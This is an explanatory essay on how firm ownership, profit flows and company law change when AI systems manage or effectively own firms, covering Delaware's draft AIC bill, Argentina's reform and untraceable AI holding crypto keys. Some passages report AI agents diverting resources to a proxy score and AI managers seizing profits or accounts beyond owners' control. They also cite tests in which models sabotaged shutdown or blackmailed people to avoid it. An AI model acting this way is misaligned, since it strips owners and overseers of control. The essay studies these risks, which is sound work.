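# What changes when a firm's profits go to AI owners with goals of their own

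## The standard model of the firm and where its profits go

In economics, a firm is an organisation that buys labour, materials and equipment, uses them to make a product and sells it. Economists usually model it as a single decision-maker that seeks the largest possible profit. They also assume, usually without saying so, that the profit goes to people, who spend it on what they want. Much of the case for letting firms pursue profit depends on both assumptions. The firm earns money by making what customers will pay for, its owners live on that money, and both customers and owners are human.

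Artificial intelligence (AI) gives a reason to examine each assumption separately. Software that can plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision might manage a firm, and might one day also decide what happens to its profit. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask what happens to the standard theorems about markets when the participants are artificial agents whose goals came from commercial training. The answer depends on which part of the firm the AI takes over, so this section first describes the ordinary firm.

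### A firm that maximises profit

Profit is the revenue a firm has left after paying for wages, materials, rent, interest and taxes. In the textbook model, whoever runs the firm chooses the inputs and output that maximize profit.

Suppose the firm is the only seller of its product. To sell Q units it must set the price P = 100 − Q, so every extra unit it wants to sell lowers the price of all of them by 1. Making a unit costs 10, however many it makes. Then

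profit = (100 − Q) × Q − 10 × Q = 90Q − Q².

As output grows, revenue rises at the rate 100 − 2Q (marginal revenue) and cost rises at the rate 10 (marginal cost). Expanding output raises profit until the two are equal, at Q = 45, and lowers it after that. The firm therefore sells 45 units at a price of 55, takes in 2,475, spends 450 on production and keeps a profit of 2,025. Selling 44 or 46 units would give a profit of 2,024.

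CORE Econ's online textbook chapter *The firm and its customers* describes a carmaker of the same type, with a constant cost of $14,400 per car, which does best by selling 32 cars at $27,200 each. The carmaker also has fixed costs of $80,000, which it must pay however many cars it makes. If these rise by $1,000, profit falls by $1,000, but the best price and quantity stay the same. Similarly, if a fixed 500 is taken out of the invented firm's profit, the firm still does best by selling 45 units at 55. How profits are used need not affect how the firm earns them, which is roughly why owners with very different plans for the money can agree on wanting more of it.

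CORE Econ also deducts the return that shareholders could have earned by investing elsewhere, and calls the rest "economic profit". The wider meaning of profit, which includes this return, is more useful for tracing where the money goes, because the return also reaches the owners and somebody decides how to spend it.

Economists usually assume that firms maximise profit, though nobody believes that every firm does so fully. CORE Econ's *The firm and its employees* defends the assumption as a reasonable simplification for most purposes, because profits are the basis of the owners' wealth and competition punishes or eliminates firms that do not make enough of them. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, criticised the textbook firm as a "black box" and wrote that economists had little to offer on how the people inside it, who want different things, come to produce a profit-maximising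 result. They also warned against treating an organisation as a person with motives, which is relevant when predicting what "the firm" will do under an unusual owner.

### Where the money goes

The firm's 2,475 of revenue came from customers. Economists trace where customers get their money with the circular flow of income, an account of the payments between firms and households. Households receive wages for working at firms and profits for owning them. They spend these wages and profits on what firms sell, and that spending becomes the firms' revenue.

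If the invented firm were the whole economy and all its costs were wages, households would receive 450 as workers and 2,025 as owners. The total, 2,475, is exactly enough to buy the firm's 45 units at 55 each. Real economies also have saving, taxes and foreign trade, but the accounts balance in the same way.

*The Circular Flow of Income*, a textbook chapter, explicitly assumes that a firm's income "must ultimately end up in the hands of real people", on the grounds that somebody owns every firm and "shareholders live in houses too". This describes economies so far well. A company may own another company, and a pension fund may own shares in both, but the chain of ownership still ends with pensioners.

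The formal version is in Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, the paper behind much of the modern theory of markets. Leaving aside income from selling things the household already holds, their budget for a household is

spending = wages + (its share of firm 1 × profit of firm 1) + (its share of firm 2 × profit of firm 2) + …

and so on through all the firms. No share is negative, and for each firm the shares add up to 1, so no part of any profit can go missing. Saving needs no separate term, because Arrow and Debreu count the same good at two dates as two goods: a household that saves is buying something for later. Their firms are price takers, meaning that each is too small to affect the prices at which it buys and sells, whereas the invented firm sets its own price. The budget has the same form in both cases.

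Arrow and Debreu call the shareholders "consumption units", which are typically families or individuals but can also be institutions. Mathematically, such a unit needs a consistent and continuous ranking of the bundles of goods it might consume, some initial holdings, and wants that no bundle fully satisfies. Some of their examples are plainly about humans (nobody can work more than 24 hours in a day), but an AI system with its own stable ranking could also be a consumption unit, and the equations would still balance.

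AI ownership would change how the results should be interpreted. Under suitable assumptions, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make one participant better off without making another worse off. An economy in which AI systems held most of the shares and bought most of the goods could meet this standard. A very unequal human economy could too, because the standard doesn't depend on how goods are divided among people, but in that economy everyone whose gains count is a person.

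Korinek (2018) described this asymmetry in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*. In Korinek's account, conventional economics treats humans as agents, who supply labour and absorb consumption spending, and machines as objects, which absorb investment spending. A machine gets electricity and repairs because they help it produce something for a human. Korinek proposed a framework that treats humans and machines alike.

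### The two halves of ownership

*Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) defines a firm's owners as the persons who hold two rights: the right to control the firm and the right to take its net earnings. The two rights usually go together. The right to control the firm covers deciding what it does, including who manages it. The right to the earnings is called the residual claim because the owner gets what is left after the firm has paid everybody else.

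Giving the same person control and the right to the profit discourages bad decisions. Someone with both rights in the invented firm loses money by choosing 30 units, which would bring a profit of 1,800, instead of 45. Without the right to the profit, that person has no money at stake and may run the firm carelessly or for some other purpose. Some firms separate the two rights anyway. In a non-profit, somebody has control but nobody may pocket the surplus. Hansmann describes such firms as ownerless or, seen another way, as owning themselves.

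In large companies, shareholders hold both rights on paper, but the right to control often amounts to a periodic vote for the board of directors. When thousands of people each own a small share, few find even voting worth the effort, and Hansmann accepts that the management may then be "effectively self-appointing". He still calls the shareholders owners because they keep the formal right. That convention is sensible for a lawyer or an organisational economist, but it can mislead anyone trying to predict who will actually decide what a firm's profits buy.

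### Managers with aims of their own

Owners who hire someone else to run the firm face what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal hires an agent to perform a service and lets the agent make some of the decisions. If both pursue their own interests, the agent will sometimes make decisions the principal would not have wanted. Jensen and Meckling applied this to shareholders and managers. The resulting agency costs are what the shareholders spend on monitoring the manager, what the manager spends on guaranteeing good conduct, and the loss that remains despite both.

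The central mechanism in Jensen and Meckling is that the smaller the manager's stake, the more of the firm's money goes on things only the manager wants. Their list of such things includes friendly staff, charitable gifts and a bigger computer than the firm needs. Suppose the manager of the invented firm spends 100 of its money on a grander office, so that profit drops from 2,025 to 1,925. A manager who owns all the shares bears the full 100, and will spend it only if the office is worth that much to them. A manager with 95 per cent of the shares, Jensen and Meckling's own example, bears 95. One with 10 per cent bears 10, and one with no shares bears nothing apart from the risk of dismissal.

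The manager may bear this loss instead of the outside shareholders. Suppose a founder sells half of the firm and stays on as manager, and that the firm is worth one year's profit. If the buyers expect perks to reduce that profit from 2,025 to 1,825, they will offer half of 1,825. The founder then has 912.50 in cash and shares worth another 912.50, and so bears the entire fall of 200 in the firm's value, though the perks partly make up for it.

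This depends on buyers being right, on average, about what the manager will do. They have centuries of experience with human managers but much less with AI managers. Hadfield and Koh compare the designer of AI systems to a principal who cannot write a complete contract. The designer cannot specify in advance everything the systems should be rewarded for, so "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". But one familiar source of conflict might shrink. Jensen and Meckling thought the most important cost was probably lost effort, because a manager with a small stake has little reason to look for difficult new ventures. Hadfield and Koh point out that most humans dislike work and that designers could, in principle, build AI agents that do not shirk.

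The usual ways of getting managers to act in owners' interests do not all carry over to AI systems. As CORE Econ describes them, owners tie managers' pay to the share price, and boards monitor managers and can dismiss them. Tying pay to the share price works on a manager who wants money. It would work on an AI system only if the system had some use for money and the owners could set the terms on which it was paid. Monitoring and dismissal look more promising, but they too rely on shareholders making an effort, and each shareholder can leave that to the others.

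### Tool, manager or owner

*AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Korinek, 2026) outlines a path for AI from tool to adviser to agent to autonomous actor. Three positions are enough to trace where the profits go.

| Role of the AI | What the AI decides | Who can overrule it | Who decides what the profit buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | How to do a task that a manager has set | The human manager | People |
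| Manager (an AI-run firm) | Inputs, output and price | Shareholders, through the board | People, out of the profit that the AI leaves them |
| AI owner | How to spend the profit | Possibly nobody | The AI system |

An AI owner is an AI system that decides how a firm's profit is spent, for ends that no person has set, whether or not the law calls it the owner. Only this role breaks the assumption that profits serve people. If an AI owner took over the invented firm's whole residual claim, and price and output stayed the same, households would have their 450 in wages, enough to buy about 8 of the 45 units. The AI owner would have 2,025 to spend. Total spending would still be 2,475, so measured national income would not change.

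An AI manager can do a great deal of damage even when the assumption holds. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models human-owned firms that hand computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent values both the firm's expected profit and a "proxy score", for instance passing a test without doing the work the test was meant to check. It shifts capacity towards the score until the expected profit lost on the last unit equals the gain in score, much as Jensen and Meckling's manager weighs the office against the dividend. Diverting capacity also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm at once.

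With one set of illustrative numbers, Pinter finds three possible equilibria, in which the agents divert about 3, 35 or 87 per cent of capacity. At 87 per cent, output is roughly a third lower than at 3 per cent, and a common loss that destroys 99 per cent of output is close to certain. When Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible values instead, their central estimates gave a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion. Humans still receive all the wages and dividends in the model, though these may be ruinously small, and no AI system has a budget of its own.

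Managers and owners are less distinct than they appear in the table, because an AI manager could take over the owners' role without acquiring any shares. In large companies, senior managers already decide how much profit to pay out as dividends and how much to keep for growth. Shareholders normally have no reason to object to profit being kept, since a growing firm makes their shares more valuable, as long as the money goes into projects that will eventually pay them. If an AI manager kept the 2,025 every year and spent it on projects of its own, the shareholders would receive nothing. Economists would call it an agency cost if the AI took only 100, but if it took everything every year and no one could dismiss it, it would effectively own the firm.

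Owners might also give up part of the profit willingly. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests in a footnote that if an AI runs a company well, the human owner could rationally offer it a salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. If this arrangement raised profit by 300 and cost 200, the owner would come out ahead, and the AI would decide how to spend the 200. The paper also notes that owners have no natural inclination to let an AI use company assets for its private aims. The bargain makes sense for the owner only if paying the AI improves its performance, which nobody has yet shown.

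It would be harder for an AI system to take profits openly, in its own name, because, according to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), present company law gives the profit to the parent company that deployed it.

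## Finding out who controls the firm and who gets its profits

A parent company may be entitled to everything its AI system earns and still never see the money, if the system spends it first or keeps it where the parent cannot reach it. Legal title is therefore only the first thing to check. Four questions sort out most cases:

1. Who holds legal title to the firm, meaning ownership that a court would enforce?
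2. Who can replace the manager or change its goals?
3. Who receives distributions, meaning the payments a firm makes to its owners?
4. Who decides what the money buys, including any profit the firm keeps?

Suppose a pension fund owns all of the invented firm, which makes a profit of 2,025, pays out 1,025 and keeps 1,000 for a new machine. The fund holds legal title and elects the board, which can dismiss the manager. The fund also receives the 1,025, and pensioners eventually decide what it buys. The manager decides how to spend the other 1,000, but the board can overrule the choice. An AI system could take the manager's job without changing the fund's rights, the board's powers or who decides what the 1,025 buys.

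An AI owner has secure control of the profits only while nobody can replace the system or change its goals, because anyone who can retrain it can also take back control of the spending. Legal control may differ from practical control. For instance, shareholders might have the legal right to dismiss an AI manager but be unable to do so because the system controls all the firm's accounts.

### Delaware's draft bill

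*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in Delaware, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, so the state's company law reaches well beyond its borders. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which has an AI agent as its manager and exactly one owner, called the member. The draft's definition of an AI agent refers to "specific, predetermined goals", so the drafters seem to have had in mind a manager whose goals are set by someone else.

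The member holds title, and the AI agent cannot hold the member's interest, which is a share of the profits and losses and the right to receive distributions. The company chapter of the draft allows the member to be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or limited liability company (LLC). At first, AICs would exist only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial lasting 30 months. Only an entity can apply to join, and the draft's definition of "entity" excludes individuals, so the immediate owner of every AIC in the trial would be another organisation. The same definition applies to an AIC's trading partners, so the trial would provide little evidence about AI-run firms selling directly to households.

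The draft gives the member a fair amount of control. The member designates the AI agent and may change its structure, abilities and training, and must amend the operating agreement (the company's internal contract) only if a change would make the agreement's description of the agent wrong. If the AIC loses its manager, the member must appoint a new AI agent within 30 days and run the company in the meantime. The draft has no separate procedure for dismissing a working agent, but a member who can retrain the agent or dissolve the company has little need for one. Applicants must also swear that they are technically able to shut the agent down, and state officials can end a test early and order the company to dissolve.

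The agent must keep signed records of everything it does, and the member may see any of them. Only the member may start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction, which is hard to reconcile with that restriction. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the private side of the project, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

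Managers normally owe their company fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully in its interest. Under the draft, the member instead owes these duties to the AIC. No clause places them on the AI manager, though general legal principles might. Only the member can sue in the AIC's name, so it is unclear who would enforce the member's duties while the AIC is solvent.

Either the member or the AI agent may decide to make a distribution, provided that the AIC stays "adequately capitalized" afterwards. This means the company must be able to continue in business, have enough capital for that business and pay its debts on time. It must also have cash at least equal to a minimum capital amount, which the Secretary of State would set, and total assets greater than that amount plus all its liabilities, including claims that may never fall due.

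Suppose the invented firm is an AIC with a minimum capital amount of 500. It began the year with 500 in cash, has earned 2,025, and faces a lawsuit that could cost it 300. It must have more than 800 left after any distribution, so it can pay the member slightly less than 1,725. If the agent had spent 1,000 of the profit on a project of its own that left nothing of value, the limit would be just under 725, because the member's right to order a distribution applies only to what the agent has not spent.

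The member also has to put in more money whenever the AIC falls below the required level, and creditors can enforce this obligation. An ordinary shareholder with limited liability can lose only the original investment. At least on paper, the AIC's member is therefore more exposed to the company's losses than the phrase "liability shield" suggests.

A member could sign some of these powers away. The draft's list of rules that an operating agreement may not change omits the member's rights to order distributions and to dissolve the company at will, so an agreement could apparently leave both decisions to the agent. The power to change the agent's training seems harder to sign away, because it is in a clause that overrides the agreement. An AIC might therefore keep its profit for years at the agent's discretion, while the member still had a way to regain control.

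### Whether the chain of owners has to reach a person

If the member is an organisation, somebody has to own that organisation. Suppose a company called Birch LLC is the member of Alder AIC. The draft prohibits one AIC from being the member of another, but it has no rule about who may own Birch. An AIC may do whatever is necessary or convenient for its stated purpose, so if Alder's purpose included holding investments, it could apparently buy the whole of Birch. Alder would then own the company that owns Alder. It could pay 1,700 to Birch, Birch could pay it back, and no household would receive anything.

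A person would still have to start the loop by founding Birch, getting Alder into the trial and then selling or giving Birch to Alder. An AIC's public certificate must name its member, so the public could see a new member but not a change in who owns the member. Quinn points out that the draft would exempt many records submitted to the regulators from Delaware's freedom of information law, so outsiders might have trouble learning of such a change.

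Several provisions make the loop harder to build. A committee of officials, lawyers and technologists chooses who enters the trial, and the state can stop any test that it considers contrary to public policy. The AIC must also give its registered agent, the firm that accepts legal papers for it, the name of a living human who represents the member, but that person need not own anything. Existing Delaware law would require Birch's directors to be human if it were a corporation, but there is no equivalent rule for LLCs. A human director or representative only guarantees that a person can sign and answer letters, and the profit may still go elsewhere.

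The draft is stricter when a chain of ownership ends without an owner. If Birch dissolved, it would cease to be Alder's member, and an AIC without a member must dissolve too. No operating agreement can change that. The loop survives because each company in it always has an owner. There is no sign that the drafters intended to allow such loops, and a duty to name the people at the end of the chain would probably prevent them.

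Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that the proposal was still a draft and that nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, expects it to be introduced in 2027. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer about the plan on 26 October. Comer asked for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states can do on AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

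The dispute is mostly about who pays when an AIC does harm. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the protection for members excessively generous. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez reply that autonomous software will trade anyway, and that a registered company at least gives injured parties a defendant. Delaware also has a financial interest. Spotlight Delaware reports that company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez has mentioned the fees AICs would add.

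### Argentina's bill on non-human corporations

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a more radical change. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) summarises his op-ed proposing "non-human corporations", which AI agents or robots would run, with or without human shareholders. This would break with current Argentine law, which according to the newspaper El Cronista has no concept of a company without persons, either human beings or legal persons with human representatives.

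The general reform of company law that the government sent to Congress on 29 May 2026 would allow AI to run a company in two ways, both described in *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval. Companies could do business entirely through AI agents or other autonomous systems, with no employees, if their names included the word "Automated". The bill would also create a company type modelled on the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which members hold digital tokens and a program on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, carries out decisions.

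The DAO form involves people more than Milei's description implies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, notes that a DAO must have a human legal representative for any act that needs a person's signature. Under article 260 of the bill, its administrators must also be human. It also needs a promoter, who signs the founding document and gets the company started. The promoter has unlimited liability for the obligations the company takes on at formation, but that liability to outsiders ends once the company is properly registered. A promoter could owe a great deal in the first weeks and have no claim on the profit afterwards.

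Marval's summary mentions no special rule for the profits of automated companies, so profit presumably goes to whoever holds the shares or tokens, as usual. For the DAO form, the founding document must explain how the program ensures that only those who have passed an identity check can buy or transfer tokens. The company dissolves if a change to the program removes these checks. These rules are stricter than Delaware's draft, which identifies only the immediate member. But an identified holder could be another company, and Marval notes that the bill would let single-member companies own other single-member companies.

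Milei also said that companies would have to disclose their ultimate beneficial owners, the people who own them directly or through other companies. A company with no shareholders would have nobody to disclose and nobody to pay profits to, so the surplus would presumably stay in the company. Strictly, nobody would own such a company, because the bill does not make an AI system a legal person, though Stanciuc's article describes the arrangement as letting AI agents own it. The software could still decide how to spend the surplus, but the company's human representative might refuse to sign.

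Opponents have focused on accountability. PYMNTS quotes one criticism that calls the plan "programmed impunity". A separate bill in Argentina's lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, also covers automated companies and DAOs, but its title, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, includes human responsibility, and the bill addresses how to identify real owners.

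### A company with no members

American law may already allow something similar. Since 2014 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that software can control property through an ordinary LLC, because an operating agreement can tie a company's actions to almost anything, including a program's output. In his method, a person forms an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program determines, and transfers some money to the company. The person then resigns. The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue, while the program determines what it does.

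The program would own nothing, because the assets would belong to a company that has no owner. If the invented firm took this form, it could not distribute its 2,025, because it would have no members to receive it. In this respect it would resemble the non-profits that Hansmann calls ownerless, although a non-profit has people in charge.

Whether such a company has an AI owner depends on what the founder wrote in the operating agreement. If the agreement required the program to spend every surplus on malaria nets, the program would be carrying out the founder's wishes after the founder had left, much as the trustees of an old charity do. If the agreement let a capable AI system choose its own projects, the spending would serve goals that no person had set.

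The resignation is the weakest step. State statutes commonly dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a certain period, often 90 days. Bayern reads some of these provisions as defaults that an operating agreement can override. That reading is less promising in Delaware, where an LLC continues after its last member leaves only if a new member joins. Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, have doubted that courts would accept such an arrangement, since legislators wrote these statutes for businesses that have owners. But a court can act only when somebody brings a case, and a company that paid its bills and taxes might give nobody a reason to bring one.

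Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez cite a 2023 essay in *Science*, co-written by Nay, that found no clear obstacle in several states' laws to a company run by software with no person in charge. But according to Government Technology, Patibanda-Sanchez said that AI probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the process. Bayern's method avoids this problem because a person starts the company and later leaves. The method would fail for an AIC, which cannot outlive its last member.

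### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to AI, along with animals and inanimate objects. A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts and be sued, so an AI system cannot legally own a firm in these states.

A company is already a legal person, so an AI system that manages one can sign contracts and spend money in the company's name without any rights of its own. A ban on AI personhood does not affect who can retrain the system or who decides how to spend the profit. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by barring AI systems from owning property and from serving as company officers or directors. Even under that bill, a human director could approve all of an AI system's recommendations without reading them.

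Delaware's draft moves slightly in the other direction by defining "person" to include an AI agent when the word refers to a company's manager. This looks like a drafting convenience, since it gives the agent no right to own anything. It is less clear how a Utah court would treat a Delaware AIC, though the AIC could argue that it was asking the court to recognise a company and not the software that runs it.

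*How to Count AIs* proposes a more deliberate version of the AI-run company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. AI systems would run it, human beings would own it, and it could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its main purpose is to let an injured person trace an AI system's actions to a legal entity with assets and known owners. The proposal relies partly on the AI managers having reason to guard the company's resources and to share control only with systems that have the same goals. This might make an A-corp's behaviour more consistent, but it would also give the managers some say over their successors. The owners would need the power to override that choice, or they could lose control of the company while still owning it.

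### Holding the keys without holding title

Banks open accounts only for legal persons. Cryptocurrency has no such restriction, because control of it depends on a private key, a secret number used to sign payments. The network carries out any payment with a valid signature, whether a person or a program signed it. An AI system with the only copy of a key can therefore spend money that it has no legal right to own.

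Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X, is the best-known case that looks like AI ownership. Andy Ayrey, who lives in New Zealand, created it. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Later that year its posts helped popularise a joke cryptocurrency, and admirers sent it tokens that were soon worth more than a million dollars on paper. News reports often called it the first AI millionaire.

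Truth Terminal does not legally own the coins, because a chatbot cannot hold title to property. Ayrey has said that he would like it to own itself one day, and has set up a non-profit organisation to hold its assets in the meantime. As long as people run that organisation and can move the coins, they can overrule the chatbot on what the money buys. Ayrey may choose to follow the chatbot's wishes, but he can stop whenever he wants. Truth Terminal shows that people will give money to an AI system, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI system can keep money against a person's will.

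Whether a system really controls its funds depends on whether anyone else has a copy of the key, and whether anyone can switch the system off or change its instructions. If its developer can do either, the developer is in control in practice. If nobody can, a court might still rule that the coins belong to the developer, but the developer could not collect them.

### AI that nobody can trace

The AI system's developer may be unknown. Frank Fagan, a legal scholar, examines this situation in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*. If a court can trace the system to an owner, Fagan would apply the doctrine of accession, under which the owner of a thing also owns what it produces, as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. The system's profits would then belong to its owner, no matter how independently the system earned them.

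Accession doesn't settle who owns an AI system when carelessness, deliberate concealment or the system's own behaviour has broken the trail to its owner. For these cases, Fagan turns to first possession, the old rule for wild animals and abandoned goods, under which whoever takes control becomes the owner. The rule is meant to give people a reason to capture a stray AI system and put it to productive use, and to create an owner whom the authorities can hold responsible.

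Taxes make this more pressing. The economist Tyler Cowen has raised the possibility of AI systems that nobody owns or taxes. If the invented firm pays a 20 per cent tax on its 2,025, it keeps 1,620, and an untaxed rival with the same earnings has 25 per cent more to reinvest. Fagan worries that people would deliberately cut the link to their AI systems to get this advantage. In reply to Cowen, Fagan argues that the law need not leave such systems unowned, and suggests bounties and subsidies for whoever captures them. A captured system would again have an owner who can pay the tax.

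An honest owner would have little reason to disown the AI system, since giving up the firm to save 405 would also mean giving up the other 1,620. Disowning it makes financial sense only if the former owner keeps some private way of getting the money out, perhaps a copy of the key. In that case a person still decides what the profit buys, and the AI system helps hide this. Investigators who find an AI system that seems to have no owner would do well to look for that person first.

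Fagan's remedy, first possession, rewards whoever takes control, but it is hard to take control of a system that holds the only copy of its keys. A bounty might pay someone to seize the servers, but that person couldn't move the coins unless the servers held the key. The rule seems most useful for systems that someone has lost or abandoned, and least useful for those that can resist capture.

### The cases compared

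Apart from the personhood bans and Truth Terminal, the cases below are proposals or legal arguments. The answers for the ownership loop and the company without shareholders come from reading the bills, and no court has tested them.

| Case | Status | Who holds legal title | Who can replace the AI or change its goals | Who receives distributions | Who decides what the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
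| Delaware AIC | Draft bill | The member, which is an organisation during the trial | The member; officials can close the company | The member | The member's owners; the AI for profit it keeps |
| AIC in an ownership loop | Possible reading of the draft | Two companies that own each other | Officials; otherwise whoever manages the two companies | Each company in turn | Possibly the AI |
| Argentine company with shareholders or token holders | Bill in Congress | The holders | The holders, through those who run the company | The holders | The holders; the AI or human administrators for profit it keeps |
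| Argentine company without shareholders | Milei's description of the bill | Nobody | Unclear; in the DAO form, human administrators | Nobody | Possibly the AI, with a human signature where the law requires one |
| Memberless LLC | Disputed legal argument | Nobody | Nobody inside it; a court could dissolve it | Nobody | The software, within the founder's instructions |
| Firm in a state that bans AI personhood | Law in at least three states | People or companies, never the AI | Depends on the firm | The title holders | Depends on the firm |
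| A-corp | Academic proposal | Human owners | The owners, if they can override the AI managers | Human owners | The owners, apart from what they let the AI spend |
| Truth Terminal | Exists | Ayrey's non-profit, on its founder's account | Ayrey | No regular distributions | People, perhaps following the chatbot's wishes |
| Untraceable AI with its own keys | Conjecture | Nobody known; under Fagan's rule, whoever captures it | Nobody, until capture | Nobody, or a hidden person | The AI, or a hidden person |

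## Establishing what the AI wants

To predict what an AI system will buy with a firm's profit, economists need a description of its goals that is precise enough to calculate with. They describe a person's goals with an objective, a formula that scores every possible outcome, and assume that the person picks the available outcome with the highest score. They can do the same for an AI owner. The formula only has to predict what the system will choose, so economists can use it without deciding whether the system feels or desires anything.

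### A goal written as a formula

Suppose an AI owner spends s₀ this year, s₁ next year, s₂ the year after, and so on. A simple objective is the discounted sum of the value of that spending:

V = u(s₀) + d × u(s₁) + d² × u(s₂) + …

Here u(s) is the value the owner gets from spending s in one year, and d is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight given to later benefits. An owner with a discount rate of 3 per cent has d = 1/1.03, or about 0.97. The owner chooses the spending plan with the highest V among those it can afford. Its behaviour then depends on what it values, whether it ever has enough, its discount rate, and whether it cares how the firm behaves or only what the money buys.

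The AI's goals determine which spending counts. An owner that wants only computing power gets value from buying computers and electricity and none from buying paintings. If it wanted paintings instead, the formula could stay the same, but the invented firm's profit of 2,025 would go to different sellers. Prices also matter, because if computers double in price, the same spending buys half as many and the value of a given s falls.

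Whether the AI ever has enough depends on the shape of u. If u(s) = s, each extra unit of money is worth as much as the last, and the AI always wants more. Suppose u(s) rises with spending up to 500 a year and then stays flat. The AI has no use this year for 1,525 of the 2,025. It might save the money, give it away or leave it idle. Arrow and Debreu ruled out consumers like this, so their results don't automatically cover an economy in which such an owner holds shares.

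The shape of u also determines how the owner treats risk. Suppose an owner can choose between a certain 500 and a coin toss that pays 2,025 or nothing. The owner with u(s) = s takes the toss, which is worth 1,012.5 to it on average. The owner with the cap takes the certain 500, because it values 2,025 no more than 500, so the toss is worth only 250 to it on average. But an owner that is easy to satisfy isn't always cautious. If it wanted only a single project that cost 2,000 and had no use for a smaller sum, it would take the toss.

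The discount rate affects whether the owner spends now or waits. Suppose the owner can spend 2,025 now, or lend it at 5 per cent interest and spend 2,126.25 next year. If u(s) = s and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the later sum is worth 2,126.25 / 1.03, or about 2,064, so the owner waits. At 10 per cent it is worth about 1,933, so the owner spends now. The choice is all or nothing only because every unit of spending is equally valuable. If u(s) = √s, each extra unit is worth less than the last, and an owner with the 3 per cent rate spends about 1,018 now and 1,058 next year. Over decades, small differences between owners' discount rates can greatly affect how much each owns.

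So far the owner has cared only about what money buys. If it also cares how the firm behaves, the objective needs another term:

V = [u(s₀) − w × h₀] + d × [u(s₁) − w × h₁] + …

In this version h measures something the firm does, such as the tonnes of pollution it emits or the lies it tells, and w is how much the owner minds. Suppose the invented firm emits one tonne of pollution per unit, u(s) = s and w = 10. The owner then acts as if a unit cost 20 to make instead of 10, so the firm makes 40 units instead of 45 and its profit drops from 2,025 to 2,000. A negative w describes an owner that likes what h measures. For example, an owner that enjoyed pleasing customers would give up some profit to do it.

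### Why the instructions do not settle the goal

An analyst cannot find u, d and w just by reading what the developers told the system to do. Most AI agents today are built on language models, which learn to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Developers then train these models further, in several stages that Hadfield and Koh describe. They may reward outputs that human evaluators would score highly or that fit a list of written principles. They may also add filters and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users generally cannot see. The prompt is the easiest part to read, but developers add it last, to a model with hundreds of billions of learned numbers that nobody can yet translate into a list of goals.

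Rewarding an AI during training doesn't establish what it wants, because a reward is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. Suppose a developer trains a system on shop tasks in which making money and pleasing the customer always go together. The system would earn the same rewards whether it learned to value profit or pleased customers. The developer would see the difference only later, when a customer asked for something that would lose the shop money, or when the system had profit to spend and no instructions for spending it.

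Training a language model on one task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In an experiment cited by Hadfield and Koh, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write security flaws into the code that users requested. When a user was having trouble with a spouse, the resulting model suggested hiring an assassin, which the original model did not do. A developer who knows exactly what a model was trained to do may therefore still not know how it will behave in other situations. However, the researchers used bad training deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary commercial training produces hidden goals.

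The goal may also change over time. Developers can retrain a system, and Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that a system might alter its own preferences to better satisfy the ones it already has. For instance, an owner that made itself stubborn might get better prices from suppliers who knew it would not give way. Systems may also resist changes that people try to make. Hadfield and Koh mention tests in which o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down, and in which a Claude model tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Anyone who uses the formula over many years assumes that u, d and w stay fixed, and would need to justify that assumption for an AI owner.

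### Measuring preferences through choices

Economists cannot observe people's goals directly either, so they infer them from choices by checking whether one objective could explain them all. If a shopper buys tea and later buys coffee, and the two cost the same both times, no fixed ranking of the two explains both purchases.

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied this test to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave it 25 budget problems in each of four areas: risk, time, sharing with another person, and food. In the risk problems, the model divided 100 points between two assets, only one of which would pay. Its choices were more consistent with a single objective than those of people who faced the same problems. But they became less consistent when the researchers described prices in a less usual way or offered a short menu of options instead of letting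 the model choose any division. This is a problem for the formula, which doesn't account for wording.

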